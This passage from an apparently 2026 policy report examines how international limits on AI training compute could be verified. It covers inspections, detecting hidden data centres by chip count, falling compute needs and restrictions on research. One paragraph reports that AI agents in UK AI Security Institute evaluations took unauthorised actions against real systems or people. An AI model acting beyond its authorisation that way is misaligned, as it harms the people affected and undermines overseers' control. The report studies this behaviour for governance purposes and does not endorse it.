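Known data centres are harder, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates on-site inspection as deployable now, although it takes a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. The strictest form of audit, designed to catch active deception, is not yet feasible. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording all the data that passes between a group of computers and the outside world. Inspectors could use the record as evidence of what the computers had done, but it would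 not reveal undeclared chips.

Hidden data centres are the weakest point. Researchers measure their size in H100s, after a widely used Nvidia chip from 2022. If each chip performs 400 trillion useful calculations a second, the sizes compare like this:

| Chips | Power | Visible signs | Time to reach 10^24 operations | Time to reach 10^25 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling equipment far too large for the building | 3 days | 29 days |
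| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Coolers like those on a hospital or hotel | 29 days | 9½ months |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | None, since it fits in a 12-metre container | 9½ months | 8 years |

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders can find most facilities of about 10,000 chips, mainly by satellite, as long as nobody is hiding them. Below that size, detection quickly becomes much harder. They also estimate that about 1 million of the world's roughly 20 million leading AI chips may have no identifiable owner, and they can't rule out a hidden site with tens of thousands of chips.

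A stricter limit is harder to check. A run of 10^25 operations, the EU's threshold, takes about a month on a cluster that satellites can probably find. The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) sets a ceiling of 10^24, which a cheat could reach in a month with 1,000 chips in a building that looks much like a hotel. Other proposals would allow up to 10^27 operations, a limit that governments could police much more easily but that would permit far more capable models.

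### What a limit on training would miss

Any fixed ceiling also becomes less effective as methods improve. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If training a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips today, 10,000 would be enough in about two years at the slow rate, or in less than seven months at the fast rate. The ceiling would have to keep falling, and violators would become harder to find.

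A ban on large training runs might slow progress in algorithmic efficiency. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of the estimated efficiency gains between 2017 and 2023 to two innovations whose benefits depend on large amounts of computation. If nobody could train at that scale, some later improvements might never produce gains.

But small experiments still matter. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) reports that developers needed fewer than eight H100s to work out about half of the innovations behind two leading models. No known method could find every group of eight chips, so the paper lists 28 ways to check restrictions on research itself, including rewards for whistleblowers, interviews with researchers and resident auditors. Many of these would be intrusive, and governments may hesitate to use even the powers they have. For example,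 no party to the Chemical Weapons Convention has ever used its right to a challenge inspection.

A limit on the size of training runs would also miss dangerous behaviour. Schwab and colleagues report that Britain's AI Security Institute recorded nineteen cases in ten evaluation runs in which agents took unauthorised action against real systems or people. Counting the operations used to train those models would not have revealed this behaviour. Other behaviour may appear only after release, when customers connect a model to new tools, train it further or let it work on a problem for longer.

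States could instead demand a guarantee that a model will refuse certain tasks, but nobody can reliably give one. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) describes this as an unsolved technical problem, even for developers acting in good faith. A government would also have to convince its rivals that it had no hidden model without the restriction.

Once a dangerous model exists, checking training loses much of its advantage. Barnett estimates that a model trained on 10,000 or 100,000 chips can run on a cluster of only a few chips. Since the developer could secretly keep a copy, inspectors would then have to find out how people were using the model, which is the same problem that makes bans on use so hard to verify.

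States have nevertheless mostly agreed to bans on use rather than limits on training. This is understandable, because a promise that nobody can check is easy to make. The weak verification in the existing bans therefore does not show that states would reject checks on training, since in most of these cases nobody asked them to accept any.

### Few cases and little time

These conclusions rest on a small number of cases, which are not independent. The United States took part in most of them, and the Trump administration alone accounts for the Shenzhen understanding, the American position in Geneva in 2026 and the dispute with Anthropic. Under a different president, several entries in the table might have been different.

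The explanations also overlap. The ban on sexual images required governments to give up little, and it dealt with a visible harm that people already condemned, so the case does not show which of these mattered more. A limit that required governments to give up much more, adopted after a visible accident, would help to separate the explanations, but there is no such case yet.

This report also includes most of its cases because a ban exists. Governments have probably dropped many stricter ideas before anyone outside heard of them. That would make bans that require little sacrifice look more typical of what states consider than they are. The vetoed Californian bill and the weakened New York one are exceptions that left a public record.

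Finally, little time has passed since general-purpose chatbots reached a wide public at the end of 2022, and the European Commission has been able to enforce the duties for the largest models for just four months. The ban on blinding lasers came nine years after the first proposal. In 1930, five years after the Geneva Protocol, there was no general ban on possessing chemical or biological weapons either.
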